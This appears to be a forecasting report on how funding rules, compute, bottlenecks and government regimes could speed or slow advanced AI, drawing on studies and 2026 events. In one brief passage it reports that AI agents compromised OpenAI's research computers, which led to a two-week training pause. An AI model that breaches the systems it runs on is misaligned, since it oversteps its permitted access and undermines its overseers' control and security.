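During World War II, the government could order inventors to keep a patent application secret, and in some fields it did so for between half and 90% of applications. *Crisis Innovation* (Gross and Sampat, 2022) reports that the orders kept sensitive technology out of sight, but also led firms that weren't government suppliers to move away from patenting in those fields and held back inventions that would have built on the secret ones. A national AI project that classified its methods could slow everyone outside it in the same way. The loss would be smaller if the project employed nearly all the best researchers.

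Kantor and Whalley studied the space race, where the difference between speed and growth is especially clear. They needed to know which American industries and counties were already good at space technology before NASA began spending heavily. NASA's choice of contractors might have been biased, so they used declassified CIA reports on Soviet space technology to identify the skills that mattered.

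Kantor and Whalley (2025) conclude in *Moonshot* that the space program had "only modest economic effects". Employment and capital at NASA's contractors often grew by 35% to 50%, according to Florida State University, where Kantor teaches. But other local industries and neighboring areas gained little, and each dollar of space spending added about 30 cents to local output, compared with 60 to 80 cents for ordinary government spending.

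Apollo put people on the moon about eight years after Kennedy's decision, and it may have brought the landing forward by decades. An economist who measured only growth would still rate it a fairly poor program. A funding program can also raise output for 30 years without helping anyone reach a particular goal sooner.

### Experiments by science funders

Azoulay and Greenblatt (2025) found that the NIH was 4% to 9.5% less likely to renew grants whose early results suggested that the scientist had taken more risks. Veugelers, Wang and Stephan (2025) found a similar bias at the European Research Council, which the European Union set up to fund risky research. Franzoni and Veugelers describe both studies, among others. Since 2025, funders have also begun testing different ways to choose projects.

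In the European study, young scientists who won a grant did more novel work than those who lost, but partly because the losers became more cautious before applying again. Any comparison of winners and losers could overstate the benefit of funding in this way, including the comparisons for Hughes and ARPA-E.

Feliciani and colleagues (2026) studied ten years of proposals to the Novo Nordisk Foundation, a private funder in Denmark. Individual reviewers scored novel and conventional proposals about equally. But after a panel discussed them, novel proposals were 1.5 to 2 percentage points less likely to be funded than conventional ones with the same scores. The average success rate was 21.4%, so closing that gap would give novel proposals roughly 8% to 10% more grants.

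One remedy for the bias against novel work is a "golden ticket", which lets each panel member fund one proposal per round without the others' agreement. Another is to draw lots among the proposals that are good enough, as the Swiss National Science Foundation and the British Academy have done. In simulations, golden tickets and some lotteries reduced the bias. Franzoni and Veugelers say that tests of these methods are still going on, so nobody knows yet whether they lead to better research, let alone faster research.

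From 1990 to 2006, officials at the US National Science Foundation could fund risky projects without asking outside reviewers. The program was very successful at producing important science, but the officials spent only a small part of the money available to them. They seem to have been reluctant to take risks even when their employer wanted them to, which suggests that this freedom alone may not be enough to get risky research funded.

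### Better rules compared with a bigger budget

The equation for technical progress can be used to roughly compare better funding rules with larger budgets. A rule that makes every researcher twice as productive doubles θ, the constant that converts effort into progress. Getting the same effect from money takes twice the budget if λ, the exponent on research effort, is 1, and four times the budget if λ is 0.5. Better rules are therefore worth more relative to extra money in fields where λ is lower.

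The table shows the most that each change could bring a date forward, assuming, as in the earlier example, that research effort doubles every nine months.

| Change | If λ = 1 | If λ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 39% more output (all papers by Hughes scientists) | 4 months | 9 months |
| 97% more output (their most-cited papers) | 9 months | 18 months |
| Twice the research budget | 9 months | 9 months |
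| Ten times the research budget | 30 months | 30 months |

The real gain would probably be much smaller than in the first two rows. Those figures are based on the generous assumptions that the Hughes effect came entirely from the rules, that it would start at once, and that more papers would mean proportionally faster progress toward the goal.

Even a gain of a few months would be worthwhile, since changing the rules may cost very little. But budgets vary much more than the measured effects of rules do. Pooling the chips of the five largest AI laboratories, for example, would give a project about 3.5 times OpenAI's compute. The best-documented improvement in funding rules at most doubled output, and part of that increase came from money rather than the rules.

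### From small laboratories to AI companies

Most of these results come from people who lacked money or freedom. A Hughes scientist typically ran a group of 10 to 25 people and could change direction without disrupting anyone else's work. At an AI company, many teams contribute to the same model and share the same chips. If every researcher there were as free as a Hughes scientist, the company might try more unusual ideas but would have fewer chips left for large training runs.

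Hughes also accepts only exceptional scientists, and Azoulay and his colleagues warned that nobody knows how easily its program could grow or what that would cost. A company with thousands of employees can't expect all of them to do as well as 73 carefully chosen biologists.

AI companies have already solved some of the problems these reforms address, because their managers can move people and chips from a failing project to a better one without waiting for a grant to end. The Hughes rules work by making scientists less afraid of failing, which will matter less as AI agents run more of the experiments. Committees that divide up chips may still prefer safe ideas, as the Novo Nordisk panels did, so a company could try its own golden tickets by letting some researchers use a small share of its chips without approval.

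The studies are more relevant to a government-led project, because officials would again write specifications, review proposals and decide which contracts to renew. The Air Force's detailed specifications had no measurable benefit for its contractors, and the NIH's renewal rules seem to have discouraged risky work. If a national AI project adopted practices like these, it could easily lose several of the months it gained by pooling chips.

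## What limits the speed of AI development, and who can change it

More money or a different manager speeds up AI development only by relieving a shortage. To build a better model, a company needs chips, data centers with enough electricity, computing time for experiments, and researchers to design those experiments. It also has to wait for steps that must happen one after another. A government could relieve some of the shortages within months, but others would take years, and advanced AI may arrive first.

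### Chips

A laboratory can rent a few thousand chips almost at once, but a large enough project has to wait for somebody to build a factory. In 2025 Epoch AI estimated how the wait grows with the amount a laboratory spends on compute:

| Laboratory's spending on compute | What it has to wait for | Lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Under $30 million | Rented chips | Almost none |
| $30 million to $1 billion | Delivery of its own chips | About 6 months |
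| $3 billion | A data center | 1–2 years |
| $10–30 billion | A very large data center or power plant | 2–3 years |
| $30 billion | A major upgrade to a chip factory | About 2 years |
| $300 billion | A new advanced chip factory | 4–5 years |

Factory upgrades take that long because most of the machines come from one Dutch company, ASML, which needs 12 to 18 months to deliver them. Engineers then have to install them and raise the share of chips that work. New American factories took about two and a half years to build between 2010 and 2020, so permits and other preparation may account for nearly half of the four to five years. This preparation is probably the easiest part for a government to shorten. Federal environmental reviews took an average of about four and a half years from 2010 to 2018, though Epoch AI expected them to matter less in the current political climate.

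If a government started paying for chip factories in January 2027, upgrades to existing factories would produce more chips in about 2029, and new factories would do so in 2031 or later. The AI Futures Project now thinks a Superhuman AI Researcher will probably arrive during 2027, which is too soon for this money to change the date. The money would matter more if advanced AI took longer to arrive. In August, Lifland still gave a 10% chance that the Automated Coder would arrive after October 2070.

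Until new factories open, extra money mostly affects who gets the chips. Pooling and priority orders can likewise give one project several times as many chips without adding any to the world's total.

### Buildings and power

Construction is the clearest case of management saving time. xAI built its Colossus data center, with over 100,000 H100 chips, in 122 days. Epoch AI considers one to two years normal, so xAI saved eight to 20 months.

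Larger data centers are harder to build quickly. Colossus needs around 300 megawatts, while Meta's Hyperion site needs more than 1.5 gigawatts and will take four to five years to build. Builders can work on several halls at once, but they may want to learn from the first before starting the others. Large American power plants have taken two to six years to build. A company can save some of this time by applying for permits before it has the money to build, and a government can save more by approving permits faster.

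Long lead times also make investors more cautious. Few would pay for a thousandfold increase in compute all at once, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, met disbelief when he tried to raise $7 trillion in early 2024. Investors would rather fund a tenfold increase and see whether it earns money before considering the next. Epoch AI estimated that each tenfold increase adds about a year to the lead time, though the true figure could be as low as four months, so investors wait longer for results each time. At its growth rate of 2.2-fold a year, OpenAI would have had a trillion dollars' worth of compute around 2030, but Epoch AI thought longer lead times would delay that until about 2035.

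A government that wanted advanced AI wouldn't have to wait for revenue. It could order the next data center before the last one opened and avoid some of that five-year delay. But private investors have been less cautious than Epoch AI expected. Compute spending at OpenAI and Anthropic has at least tripled each year, and companies are signing contracts years ahead. As long as investors accept this pace, a government has less delay to remove.

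### Dividing up the compute

Managers decide how to divide a laboratory's compute among customers, safety work and research into more capable models. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) models that choice for the period between the Automated Coder and Top-Expert-Dominating AI. In its reference case, the laboratory spends half its compute on capability research, its total compute doubles every six months, and the period lasts 18 months.

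Gan assumes that the speed of research depends on the square root of the compute it uses, so halving the compute slows research to about 71% of its former speed. His assumptions give the following results for a change that starts at the beginning of the period and lasts until the end:

| Compute for capability research | How it could happen | Length of the period |
|---|---|---|
| One-tenth as much | A government limits it to 5% of the laboratory's compute | 33 months |
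| Half as much | Managers or regulators move the other half to safety work | 22 months |
| The same | Nothing changes | 18 months |
| 1.9 times as much | The laboratory stops serving customers | 15 months |
| 3.5 times as much | The five largest laboratories merge, starting from OpenAI's share | 12 months |
| 9 times as much | One project gets every AI chip in the world | 8 months |

The merger saves six months here. Pooling would bring forward a training run of a given size by nine to 11 months, but researchers need time to turn the extra compute into better models. The AI Futures Project's example pacing rule adds 15 months, which is more than any merger would save. The square-root rule is an assumption, but under any rule with diminishing returns, a large cut would have more effect than an equally large increase.

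Some laboratories would gain little research speed by giving up their customers. Gan reports that at least 73% of one frontier laboratory's compute spending went to uses other than serving paying customers, according to its 2026 accounts. If all of that were research, giving up its customers would speed research up by only about 17%.

The law can slow research by limiting compute, but a rule about one model may achieve little. The September edition of OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that on August 7, OpenAI moved work on its Astra model into more secure environments because early evidence suggested the model might have critical hacking abilities. Over the next week, chip use for reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) on Astra-class models fell by 59%. Researchers moved most of the work to other models, which offset about 85% of the drop, so total compute for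 this kind of training fell by only about 2%.

In early September, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called on AI companies to slow down voluntarily and asked for mandatory safety rules (Kahn, 2026, *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*). The Astra case suggests that, to delay advanced AI, such rules would need to cover most of a company's research compute.

### What happens if compute slows down

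To derive their rule that time horizons grow in proportion to compute, Whitfill and colleagues start from the idea that a system's time horizon depends on its effective compute (training compute times algorithmic efficiency). Their tests on open models suggest that 1% more effective compute makes the time horizon about 0.45% longer.

Algorithms improve through research, and they assume that this research has only one input, compute for experiments. The idea production function then gives a simple result for the long run:

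growth of algorithmic efficiency = (λ/β) × growth of experiment compute

An estimate for OpenAI puts λ/β at about 0.95. If a company always splits its compute between training and experiments in the same proportions, both grow at the same rate, and

growth of time horizon ≈ 0.45 × (1 + 0.95) × growth of compute ≈ 0.9 × growth of compute

Compute counts twice in this formula because it makes the training run larger and is also used to run the experiments that improve the algorithms. The formula fits the past fairly well. A time horizon that doubles every seven months grows 3.3-fold a year. Under the formula, this requires compute to grow a little less than fourfold a year, which is close to the actual trend.

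These growth rates are logarithmic, so compute that doubles every year is growing half as fast as compute that quadruples. If growth slowed from fourfold to twofold a year, the time horizon would double every 14 months instead of every seven. A milestone three doublings away when the slowdown began would arrive 21 months late, and one six doublings away 42 months late. Harder milestones are therefore delayed longer, which is why the slowdown OpenAI projects would delay month-long tasks by seven years at an 80% success rate but by only four at 50%.

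Whitfill and colleagues also estimated that if staff kept growing while compute growth halved, the growth of the time horizon would fall by about 45% instead of 50%. Their tests of the largest models showed some signs that returns to compute fall as models get larger. If they do, the delay for week-long tasks at a 50% success rate would rise from two years to seven.

The most important assumption is that software improvements alone can't cause runaway AI progress. Some researchers expect AI systems to improve their own algorithms so quickly that progress keeps accelerating even on a fixed number of chips. This can't happen in the model, because it assumes that better AI researchers add nothing to progress.

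Evidence since then, including METR's estimate of how much AI has sped up Anthropic, has weakened that assumption without refuting it. It has also become less certain that the time horizon is growing at a steady rate. Epoch AI found that it grew 40% faster from October 2024, and that a broader index of AI capabilities grew 90% faster from April 2024. But another Epoch AI analysis attributes the acceleration to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. These models may have been a single improvement in method rather than the start of a runaway process.

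Compute is still growing quickly, so nobody has yet observed the slowdown the model describes. For now, the model is most useful for showing how much a long-range forecast depends on continued investment.

### Choosing better experiments

A laboratory can also progress faster by running better experiments on the same chips. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measured how well AI models do this compared with human experts.

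The experimenters wrote eight open-ended research tasks, such as choosing training data for a model or adapting an existing one. The AI being tested decided which experiments to run and what to conclude from them, but a separate AI wrote all the code. Each attempt could use 40 hours of work on one H100 chip, within 120 hours of real time. The experimenters also recruited 24 experts, many from leading AI companies, to attempt the tasks with the same coding AI, and compared each tested model with the best human attempt at each task.

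The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, was 2.3 times as efficient with compute as the best experts, with a plausible range from 1.15 to 4.37. It could typically match a 40-hour expert result in about 17 hours. An attempt cost $282 on average, compared with $9,123 for an expert.

An efficiency gain of 2.3 times is equivalent to about seven months of compute growth at fourfold a year, which is roughly what a government would gain by merging OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. Any company can buy access to Opus 5.5, so better choice of experiments may be a kind of good management that money can buy and that doesn't favor any particular institutional regime.

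Real laboratories would probably gain less. The tasks had quick, clear scores, and when Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four of them, the efficiency of two models roughly halved. The tasks also didn't require choosing which problem to work on. The models' efficiency doubled every three months from December 2025, but their final scores, regardless of compute used, doubled only every 14.6 months, with no sign of acceleration. The models improved more at finding good answers quickly than at finding better ones. In a sample of 540 of the models' final submissions, none contained a component that was new to the research literature, but neither did any of the experts' submissions.

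In what they call a naive extrapolation, Jaffe and Sherburn put the three-month trend into the AI Futures Project's model. The model's estimate of the chance that better choice of experiments alone would cause runaway progress rose from 51% to 88%, and its median date for superintelligence moved from mid-2030 to late 2028.

If the trend did hold inside the companies, a compute slowdown would cause less delay. Fourfold annual growth in chips doubles experiment compute twice a year, and the trend in choosing experiments would add four more doublings. Slowing chip growth to twofold a year would then reduce the total from six doublings a year to five, instead of from two to one.

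### Steps that have to wait their turn

With more chips, researchers can run more experiments at once, but they still have to wait for an experiment to end before they can learn from it. Each TasteVal attempt used one chip and ran one experiment at a time, so a model that was twice as efficient needed half as many sequential chip-hours. Doubling the number of chips would not have had the same effect.

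Suppose a round of research takes three days for people to read the last results and prepare the next experiment, and then four days of computing. If AI agents cut the human part to a few hours, a round takes a little over four days instead of seven, and the project runs more than one and a half times as fast. After that, agents can't help much unless they shorten the computing. A faster cluster can sometimes do that, so money becomes useful again at this stage.

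Another remedy is to spend more on thinking between experiments. When Jaffe and Sherburn made Opus 5.0 keep working while its experiments ran, it became 1.38 times as efficient for about 53% more money, though the estimate is uncertain enough that there may have been no gain. AI models are also getting better at predicting experimental results, and researchers can skip an experiment whose result they already know. If the trend in Jaffe and Sherburn's data continues, models would close 90% of the gap between a simple guess and the best possible prediction by October 2030.

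Laws can easily lengthen AI development by adding steps to it. For example, a government could require tests before every large training run, which would delay each run by the time the tests took. Security work can also delay training. After discovering in July 2026 that agents had compromised its research computers, OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks while it improved security.

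### What the laboratories reported in 2026

Research labor used to be hard to buy quickly because experienced AI researchers are scarce. AI agents are starting to change this, but companies disagree about how much the agents have sped up progress.

By mid-August, OpenAI's research staff were using 3.1 days of agent work for every day of human work. The November edition of OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reported that agents finished without help 46% of the two-to-four-hour tasks researchers gave them, up from 23% in March. The agents succeeded at 79% of training-run checks but failed at 75% of tasks that involved writing code to serve models (Udinmwen, 2026, *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*).

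Agents that finished 46% of a researcher's two-to-four-hour tasks unaided would make the researcher less than twice as productive, even if the researcher had no other tasks and checking the agents' work took no time. Most people also have longer tasks, which agents handle less well. Over the six months to July, OpenAI's agents needed human intervention at least once on more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks they completed.

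Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that each engineer produced about eight times as many lines of code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as before. Anthropic said this almost certainly overstates the real gain, because line counts measure quantity and not quality.

Google DeepMind was more skeptical. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), published in October, found no significant overall acceleration of AI research, although AI was automating some parts of it. About 88% of code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute. Argon scored above Google's usual trend, which the company attributed to more compute and organizational investment.

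In that explanation, the company credits both funding and organization for faster progress, but it is describing its own success and doesn't separate the effect of the chips from that of the organization. It has since given a different account. At the end of November, DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called AI's help in building its successors a major factor in the company's recent gains, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026).

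Both accounts may be partly right. AI can help a great deal with individual tasks while the slowest step still sets the pace of the whole process. Google may also have sped up between October and late November. The public evidence so far is better at showing that agents do more of the work than at measuring how much sooner the next model arrives.

### If AI does most of the research

Whitfill and colleagues cite an estimate that human labor has a weight of about two-thirds in OpenAI's algorithmic research and experiment compute has a weight of one-third. By that estimate, doubling the chips without adding staff would raise total research input by only about 26% (2^(1/3) ≈ 1.26).

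If AI did the researchers' work, the same chips would provide the labor and run the experiments. Doubling the chips would double both the number of AI researchers and the number of experiments, and therefore the research input. A bigger budget would buy much more research than it does today, and hiring would matter much less.

The median OpenAI researcher used more than $600 of AI a day in mid-August and $2,400 a day by October, at the prices customers pay. Jaffe and Sherburn valued an expert's time at $119 an hour, or about $950 for an eight-hour day. At that rate, half of OpenAI's researchers now use AI that costs at least two and a half times as much per day as an expert's time.

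A national project would then have less trouble with recruitment, because it could lose many of the researchers who opposed it and replace much of their work with agents. But the people who set the direction would still matter, perhaps more than before. High-level planning was a minimal part of what OpenAI's agents did in the summer of 2026, and a project that lost the few people who do it well could waste a great deal of compute.

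Chips could also become a tighter limit. OpenAI expects compute to matter more as agents remove other bottlenecks, and agents need chips that could otherwise run experiments. If thinking is a poor substitute for experiments, a company's millions of AI researchers would spend much of their time waiting for results. Companies would then pay even more for chips, and a government that could take chips from other users would have more power to speed up one project.

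During a runaway improvement in software, progress would continue on the chips that already exist, so money for new data centers would arrive too late to matter. A government that wanted to change when advanced AI arrives would have to act on existing compute, by pooling it in one project or limiting how much companies may use for research.

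## Whether the future regime can be forecast

Forecasting timelines separately for each institutional regime is useful only if people can tell the regimes apart and have some idea how likely each one is. A small group of forecasters and policy experts has estimated the probability of an American national project, though the estimate is very uncertain. The probabilities of the other regimes are harder to estimate, and after the events of 2026 even the present regime is hard to classify.

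### Six candidate regimes

*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), a research agenda from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), describes four ways the world might respond to advanced AI. In the one MIRI favors, countries build the legal and technical means to restrict dangerous AI work, then halt frontier development until researchers can show that it is safe to continue, which might take decades. In the second, the US government races to build advanced AI and control its development worldwide. In the third, called "Light-Touch," private companies are in charge and governments intervene little, as in recent years. In the fourth, countries slow AI development by threatening to sabotage each other's projects.

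These scenarios can overlap, since the United States could run a national project while China threatened to sabotage it. A forecaster needs categories that don't overlap. The list should also include a collapse of funding and China's combination of private laboratories and state direction. The table separates the six possibilities by who controls frontier training and what limits it.

| Regime | Who starts and stops frontier training | Boundary |
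|---|---|---|
| Competing private firms | Companies | Officials may inspect models or restrict their sale, but don't limit training |
| US national project | The US government | The government also gets the finished model to use as it likes |
| Enforced slowdown or halt | Companies or governments, within legal limits | The law keeps developers below what they could afford |
| Mutual threat of sabotage | Companies or governments | Developers hold back because they expect an attack |
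| Funding collapse | Companies | Leading developers spend less on compute than the year before, and no law requires it |
| State-directed Chinese firms | Companies, within state plans | The state steers money and chips, but companies train and own the models |

China needs its own row because companies such as DeepSeek and Alibaba train their own models, while the state finances domestic chipmakers and decides which chatbots companies may offer to the public. The two countries can be under different regimes at the same time, so a global forecast has to cover both.

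Some boundaries between regimes are easier to check than others. Spending on compute appears in company accounts, but a government that slowed its program for fear of sabotage would have good reasons to hide it, and outsiders might attribute the delay to technical trouble. Voluntary restraint is also hard to classify. OpenAI's pause in training its most capable models in September belongs under private competition because the company made the decision. If a law had required the pause, it would belong under an enforced slowdown, though the effect on when advanced AI arrives could be the same.

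### A workshop on who builds it

*The US Government's Role In Advanced AI Development* describes the most careful attempt to estimate the probability of one of these regimes. Anderson-Samways and Delaney ran a three-hour online workshop for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank. They listed 82 candidates and invited 26. The 11 who took part were six professional forecasters and five experts on US AI policy. The experts' former employers included the Defense Department, the CIA and two major AI companies.

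The workshop followed the IDEA protocol ("Investigate, Discuss, Estimate, Aggregate"). Participants practiced estimating probabilities, then wrote down their forecasts and reasons alone. Next they read each other's pseudonymous answers and looked at data on past inventions. After a discussion they gave final forecasts, which the organizers averaged without requiring participants to agree.

For the main question, forecasters and policy experts assumed that someone in the United States had built AIR-10, the system that speeds up AI research tenfold, by the end of 2035. They then estimated the chance that a government-led project had built and acquired it. The average estimate was 34%, with forecasters averaging 28% and policy experts 40%.

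The participants also gave 90% intervals, which averaged 11% to 61%. Each participant was 90% sure that an ideal forecaster with all the available information would put the probability of a national project within their interval. The average participant therefore thought such a forecaster might consider one unlikely or more likely than not.

The participants also divided the 34% among five forms of project:

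| Form | Chance | A reason for it | A reason against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consortium of laboratories | 14% | The government wouldn't have to pick a winner | Rival companies may work together badly |
| One private contractor | 9% | The company would get funding and some legal protection | The government would have to pick a winner |
| Government laboratory | 4% | The government could ban private work and hire the staff | Government laboratories are far behind in chips and talent |
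| Company nationalized partway through | 4% | A disaster might make officials act suddenly | It has little political support |
| Company compelled by law | 3% | It would be a quick response to a rival country's breakthrough | Companies are already trying to build AIR-10 |

They put the chance that the military or an intelligence agency would control a national project at 46%. Such control could affect when advanced AI arrives, because the project might exclude foreign researchers, whom the leading laboratories rely on.

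### Thirty-five past inventions

The data on past inventions covered 35 American innovations in five groups. Anderson-Samways and Delaney worked out how many in each group would have met their definition of a government-led project.

| Group | Share led by the government |
|---|---|
| Megaprojects that cost over 0.1% of US GDP | 78% |
| Ambitious projects in science and engineering | 63% |
| Technologies with both beneficial and harmful uses | 57% |
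| General-purpose technologies, which spread through the whole economy | 40% |
| Historically important AI models | 23% |

The simple average is 52%. The participants could also use a statistical tool that combined the groups. It gave 59%, with a range from 21% to 88%, if they treated every group as equally informative. Their final answer was 34%, well below what most of the history suggested but above the record for AI itself.

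They were probably right to discount the megaprojects. That group was included because very expensive projects tend to need government money. Yet Amazon alone is spending about seven times the megaproject threshold this year, so AI has become a megaproject without government funding. The record for AI models has the opposite problem, because most of them were far cheaper and less important to national security than AIR-10 would be.

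None of the 35 cases was a nationalization. That is some evidence against a takeover, but 35 cases are too few to tell whether the true rate is 1% or 5%.

The workshop barely changed participants' forecasts. Eight of the 11 participants raised theirs because of the historical data, but usually not by much, and the average width of the intervals only went from 48.9 to 50.1 percentage points. First answers also predicted final ones very well (an R² of 0.9), but this is weaker evidence. It shows only that participants stayed in roughly the same order, since the R² would be just as high if everyone had gone up by ten points. The two most skeptical participants did become less certain. One's interval widened from 2% to 16% at the start to 0% to 35% at the end.

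In 2025, forecasters on Metaculus, a public forecasting site, gave a 13% chance that a government project would develop "transformative AI". That term usually means AI that changes the world about as much as the Industrial Revolution did, which would probably come later than AIR-10. A later milestone gives a government more time to step in, so the different wording doesn't explain why the Metaculus estimate is lower than the workshop's. The eleven workshop participants and the Metaculus forecasters disagreed about how likely a government project is, and nobody has a long record of forecasting events like this one.

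### Who, but not when

Every question in the workshop was based on the assumption that AIR-10 would exist by 2035. The participants forecast who would build it but not when, so their answers can't show whether a national project would be faster or slower than private companies.

The condition also excludes some regimes, since the question wouldn't apply if a treaty halted frontier AI until 2040 or a Chinese laboratory developed advanced AI first. The 34% is therefore the chance that a US national project succeeds first in futures where nobody has stopped AI for long, not the chance that the United States will start one.

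The date matters even within those futures. Four participants thought AIR-10 might arrive within a few years, before a slow-moving government could organize anything. The AI Futures Project now expects a Superhuman AI Researcher, which might well pass the AIR-10 test, during 2027. If that is right, a government laboratory is practically ruled out and a consortium is much harder to arrange. Removing the laboratory's probability and halving the consortium's reduces the workshop's total from 34% to 23%. Even 23% is probably too high, because the workshop's definition requires the government to already control the training run that produces AIR-10, and that run could start within months.

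An error in this probability may not matter much. Suppose a national project would make AIR-10 arrive six months earlier, about as much time as merging the five largest laboratories might save. A 34% chance of a project would then make the average date two months earlier, an 11% chance about three weeks earlier, and a 61% chance less than four months earlier.

The probability of a slowdown affects the average date much more than the probabilities of the regimes in the workshop's question, which left a slowdown out. If a slowdown would delay AIR-10 by ten years, as in the *AI 2040* scenario, a 5% chance of one makes the average date six months later, and a 20% chance makes it two years later.

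### The Pentagon and Anthropic

The best test of these categories is whether they fit what the US government did in 2026. Its longest dispute was with Anthropic, which had signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025. According to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026), the Pentagon wanted to use the company's models for all lawful purposes, but Anthropic wanted assurances that the military wouldn't use them for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans.

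The talks failed, and in March the Pentagon used two laws to label Anthropic a supply chain risk. Anthropic sued in two courts. In August a federal judge in San Francisco found that one of the labels was "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*, 2026) and blocked President Trump's ban on government use of Anthropic's products. In September an appeals court in Washington upheld the other label by two votes to one (Defense News, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic*, 2026). Anthropic says the label has cost it billions of dollars in business, and it has asked the appeals court to reconsider (Law360, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*).

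The Pentagon's threat to use the Defense Production Act against Anthropic would not have counted as legal compulsion under the workshop's rules, despite the resemblance, because the Pentagon wasn't ordering the company to build a new model. The category's boundary is odd even when the government does want a new system. A company that willingly signs a contract counts as a private contractor, even if the government later uses the act to make it put that contract first, but the same project counts as compulsion if the government forces the company to sign.

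### A licensing system that may not exist

In June, Trump signed an executive order asking AI companies to give the government up to 30 days to assess frontier models before release (Cameron (2026), in *Trump's new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration's stance*). The review is voluntary, and officials got no authority to approve or block a release (Tech Times (2026), in *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models*).

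A month later, two people familiar with the matter told CNBC that the administration was deciding which companies could use the newest models. A White House official replied that the administration doesn't approve releases. The report also said the administration had asked OpenAI to limit access to GPT-5.6 (reposted as ChinaTechNews' *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models*, 2026). In August the White House finished its framework for testing models but kept it secret (CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*). By October, Conner (2026) was calling the arrangement a "de facto" licensing system in *The Many Open Questions*, though outsiders didn't know which models it covered.

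Even the agency in charge of testing has an unclear chain of command. The Commerce Department's AI center is supposed to be independent, but officials there were recently asked to report informally to a White House office, according to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026).

Anyone describing the American regime as of December 2026 would have to choose between calling it a voluntary review and calling it an unofficial license. Both leave training to the companies. But a license can delay the revenue that pays for the next model, so the choice could affect a forecast.

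### Stakes, champions and nationalization

Officials have also considered government ownership of part of the industry. In July the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had discussed giving the government a 5% stake (BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI may hand Trump a 5% stake* (2026)). A 5% shareholder can't normally tell a company what to train. But the government would profit if OpenAI grew, which might make it less willing to slow the company down.

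Calls to go further have come from the left. In *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, Ackerman (2026) argued in October that oligarchs shouldn't control what he considers a weapon of mass destruction. His concern is who holds power, and a government that agreed with him might well want AI to arrive later. Adam Thierer had already rejected government control and ownership. His R Street Institute paper, *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), compares such proposals to the calls for political control that he says follow every major technological revolution.

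Stan reported that the administration's planned list of national champions includes Anthropic, although the Pentagon labeled the company a security risk in March. A government's AI policy is hard to forecast several years ahead when its departments disagree about one company in the same year.

The Energy Department's Genesis Mission, which Trump launched in November 2025, looks more like a national project. It combines the national laboratories' supercomputers and data in a platform for using AI in scientific research. But it isn't meant to build a general system before the companies do, so it doesn't meet the definition either.

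### Testing the categories

The table applies the two-part definition of a national project to the main events.

| Move in 2026 | Could officials start or stop training? | Would the government get the model to use as it liked? | Effect on the company's money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label on Anthropic as a supply chain risk | No | No | Lost business |
| Threat to use the Defense Production Act | No | Partly, for existing models | Unclear |
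| June export order on two Anthropic models | No | No | Lost sales for 18 days |
| Review before release | No | Only to test it | Possible delay in revenue |
| 5% stake in OpenAI (discussed) | No | No | Little |
| National champions (planned) | No | No | More foreign sales |

None of these is a national project, and none limited training by law. All six therefore count as private competition, as does the hands-off policy of 2024. The category correctly describes who trains the models but is too broad to be much use. Dividing it by whether companies can release their models freely would be better.

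One workshop participant expected the government to "miss the ball" in the early stages, but it plainly hasn't ignored frontier AI, and officials now pay attention to individual models. Three participants thought the government was more likely to acquire a system after a company had built it. The Pentagon's demand for wider use of existing models fits that expectation, as does the administration's preference for more than two dozen champions over a single winner. On balance, 2026 probably made government control over the release and use of AI more likely, without making a government-led AIR-10 much more likely.

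Politics could change this again. The workshop's participants cited the 2028 and 2032 presidential elections as sources of uncertainty, and the midterms have already changed Congress. WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026) advises AI companies to expect more congressional oversight and to check their exposure in states with new attorneys general. Lawsuits by those states could force a company to change its safety practices, but that would count as an enforced slowdown only if the changes reduced training or research.

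A large appropriation by Congress, or an order telling a company when to train its models, would be a clear sign of a move toward a national project. A consortium might give less warning. One participant pointed out that it might need only coordination, not government money, so officials could bring the laboratories together without asking Congress for funds.

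## How to put institutions into a timeline model

People who build timeline models seldom forecast laws, mergers or government projects. They forecast how fast spending and research will grow, and any beliefs they have about institutions are implicit in that forecast. Basic probability theory is enough to model institutions explicitly, but estimating the numbers it requires is harder.

### Spending curves instead of governments

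In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at the foundation Open Philanthropy, used comparisons with the human brain to estimate how much compute it would take to train advanced AI, and then asked when somebody could afford that much. She assumed that the largest training run would cost $1 billion in 2025 and that the cost would double every two years until it reached 1% of US GDP. Her median date for advanced AI was 2050, according to the AI Futures Project.

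Cotra's spending curve reaches 1% of GDP, about $330 billion today, in about 2042. That is a larger share than any past crash program reached. The calculation is the same whether a company or a government pays for the training run. A forecaster who expects Congress to pay by 2030 would therefore have to redraw the curve, or flatten it if they expect a treaty.

Tom Davidson, a colleague of Cotra's, published a simpler method in 2021. He asked what people should believe if they knew little except that researchers had been trying to build human-level AI since 1956 and hadn't succeeded. He counted each year as one attempt. If the first attempt had a 1 in 300 chance of success, then after 64 failures the next has a 1 in 364 chance, and the chance of success within 16 years is about 4%. Davidson also counted attempts by research effort and by compute, which grow faster than the number of years,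 and his central estimate for 2036 was about 8%. In this method, a regime can affect the forecast only by changing the number of attempts per year.

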